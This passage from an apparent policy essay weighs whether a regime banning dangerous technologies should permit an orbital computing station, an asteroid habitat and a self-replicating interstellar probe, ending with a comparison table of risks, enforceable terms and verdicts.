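| 6,000 | 531,441 | 74% |

The danger looks negligible for the first thousand years, but the chance passes 50 per cent after about 5,600 years. This growth could not continue for ever, because settlers moving at a tenth of the speed of light would run out of new stars within reach after nearly 7,000 years. By then, however, there would be millions of settlements.

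Nearly every ban would be at risk, including those on self-replicating weapons, vacuum decay, cruelty to digital minds and races for unclaimed stars. The regime could enforce only what its engineers built into the probe. They could leave out the machinery for making further probes, or program the probe to stop after one settlement. That might restrain a simple machine, but intelligent settlers at the star could later design new probes without the limit. A nightwatchman on board could stop them, but its builders would first have to prove it would work.

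The applicant can argue that only the probe would put a society beyond the reach of a tyrant on Earth, because the station needs Earth's rockets and a tyrant's ships could reach the asteroid in under three years. But Damon Binder put the chance that somebody could trigger vacuum decay at 25 per cent, and unless the settlements became safer over time, launching the probe would add about that much to the risk of losing everything. Suppose that the settlements would save half the value of a good future if Earth went permanently wrong. By the earlier break-even formula, the launch is then worthwhile only if the chance of Earth going wrong is above 40 per cent.

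Waiting is better for anyone less pessimistic about Earth than that. After a thousand-year delay, probes could still reach almost all of the universe they can reach now, and scientists could use the time to find out whether vacuum decay is possible. The official should refuse the probe for now and offer the applicant a simpler one that can study the star but can't copy itself.

This verdict would be reversed for a regime that protects only Earth if someone proved that nothing done around one star could harm people around another. A regime that protects every mind would also need a way to prevent cruelty at the destination, which would probably still require a nightwatchman.

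### The three cases compared

The official could enforce terms on the station as long as it needed rockets and chips, and on the habitat as long as ships could overpower it. With the probe, everything would depend on decisions made before launch. The figures for the habitat and the probe rest on the assumptions above.

| | Computing station | Asteroid habitat | Self-replicating probe |
|---|---|---|---|
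| Bans at stake | Training advanced AI | Creating digital minds, and perhaps building weapons or superintelligence | Nearly all of them |
| Time for news to reach Earth | Less than a second from low orbit, about 1.3 seconds from the Moon | 14 to 31 minutes | 4.2 years |
| Time for force to arrive after a breach | Hours in low orbit, about three days at the Moon | Up to 31 months | About 46 years |
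| Terms the regime could enforce | Locks on chips, limits on launches | A limit on power, tracking of asteroids, screening of software sent to Earth | Only what engineers build in before launch |
| Best argument for permission | Running approved models harms nobody | The settlers have harmed nobody, and their minds might live very well | It could create a refuge that no tyrant on Earth could reach |
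| Best argument against | One satellite could secretly train a banned model | Millions of minds might suffer with no way out | The danger multiplies, and waiting costs almost nothing |
| Verdict if the regime guards Earth | Allow it, but only inside the regime | Allow it with limits | Refuse for now |
| Verdict if the regime guards every mind | The same, with checks on any digital minds it runs | Refuse the digital minds and the computers to run them | Refuse for now |
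| Fact that would reverse the verdict | Somebody can remove the locks by radio | For Earth, the minds could become superintelligent; for every mind, a reliable test shows that they don't suffer | No settlement could harm another star's people, and, for every mind, a proven enforcer could prevent cruelty |
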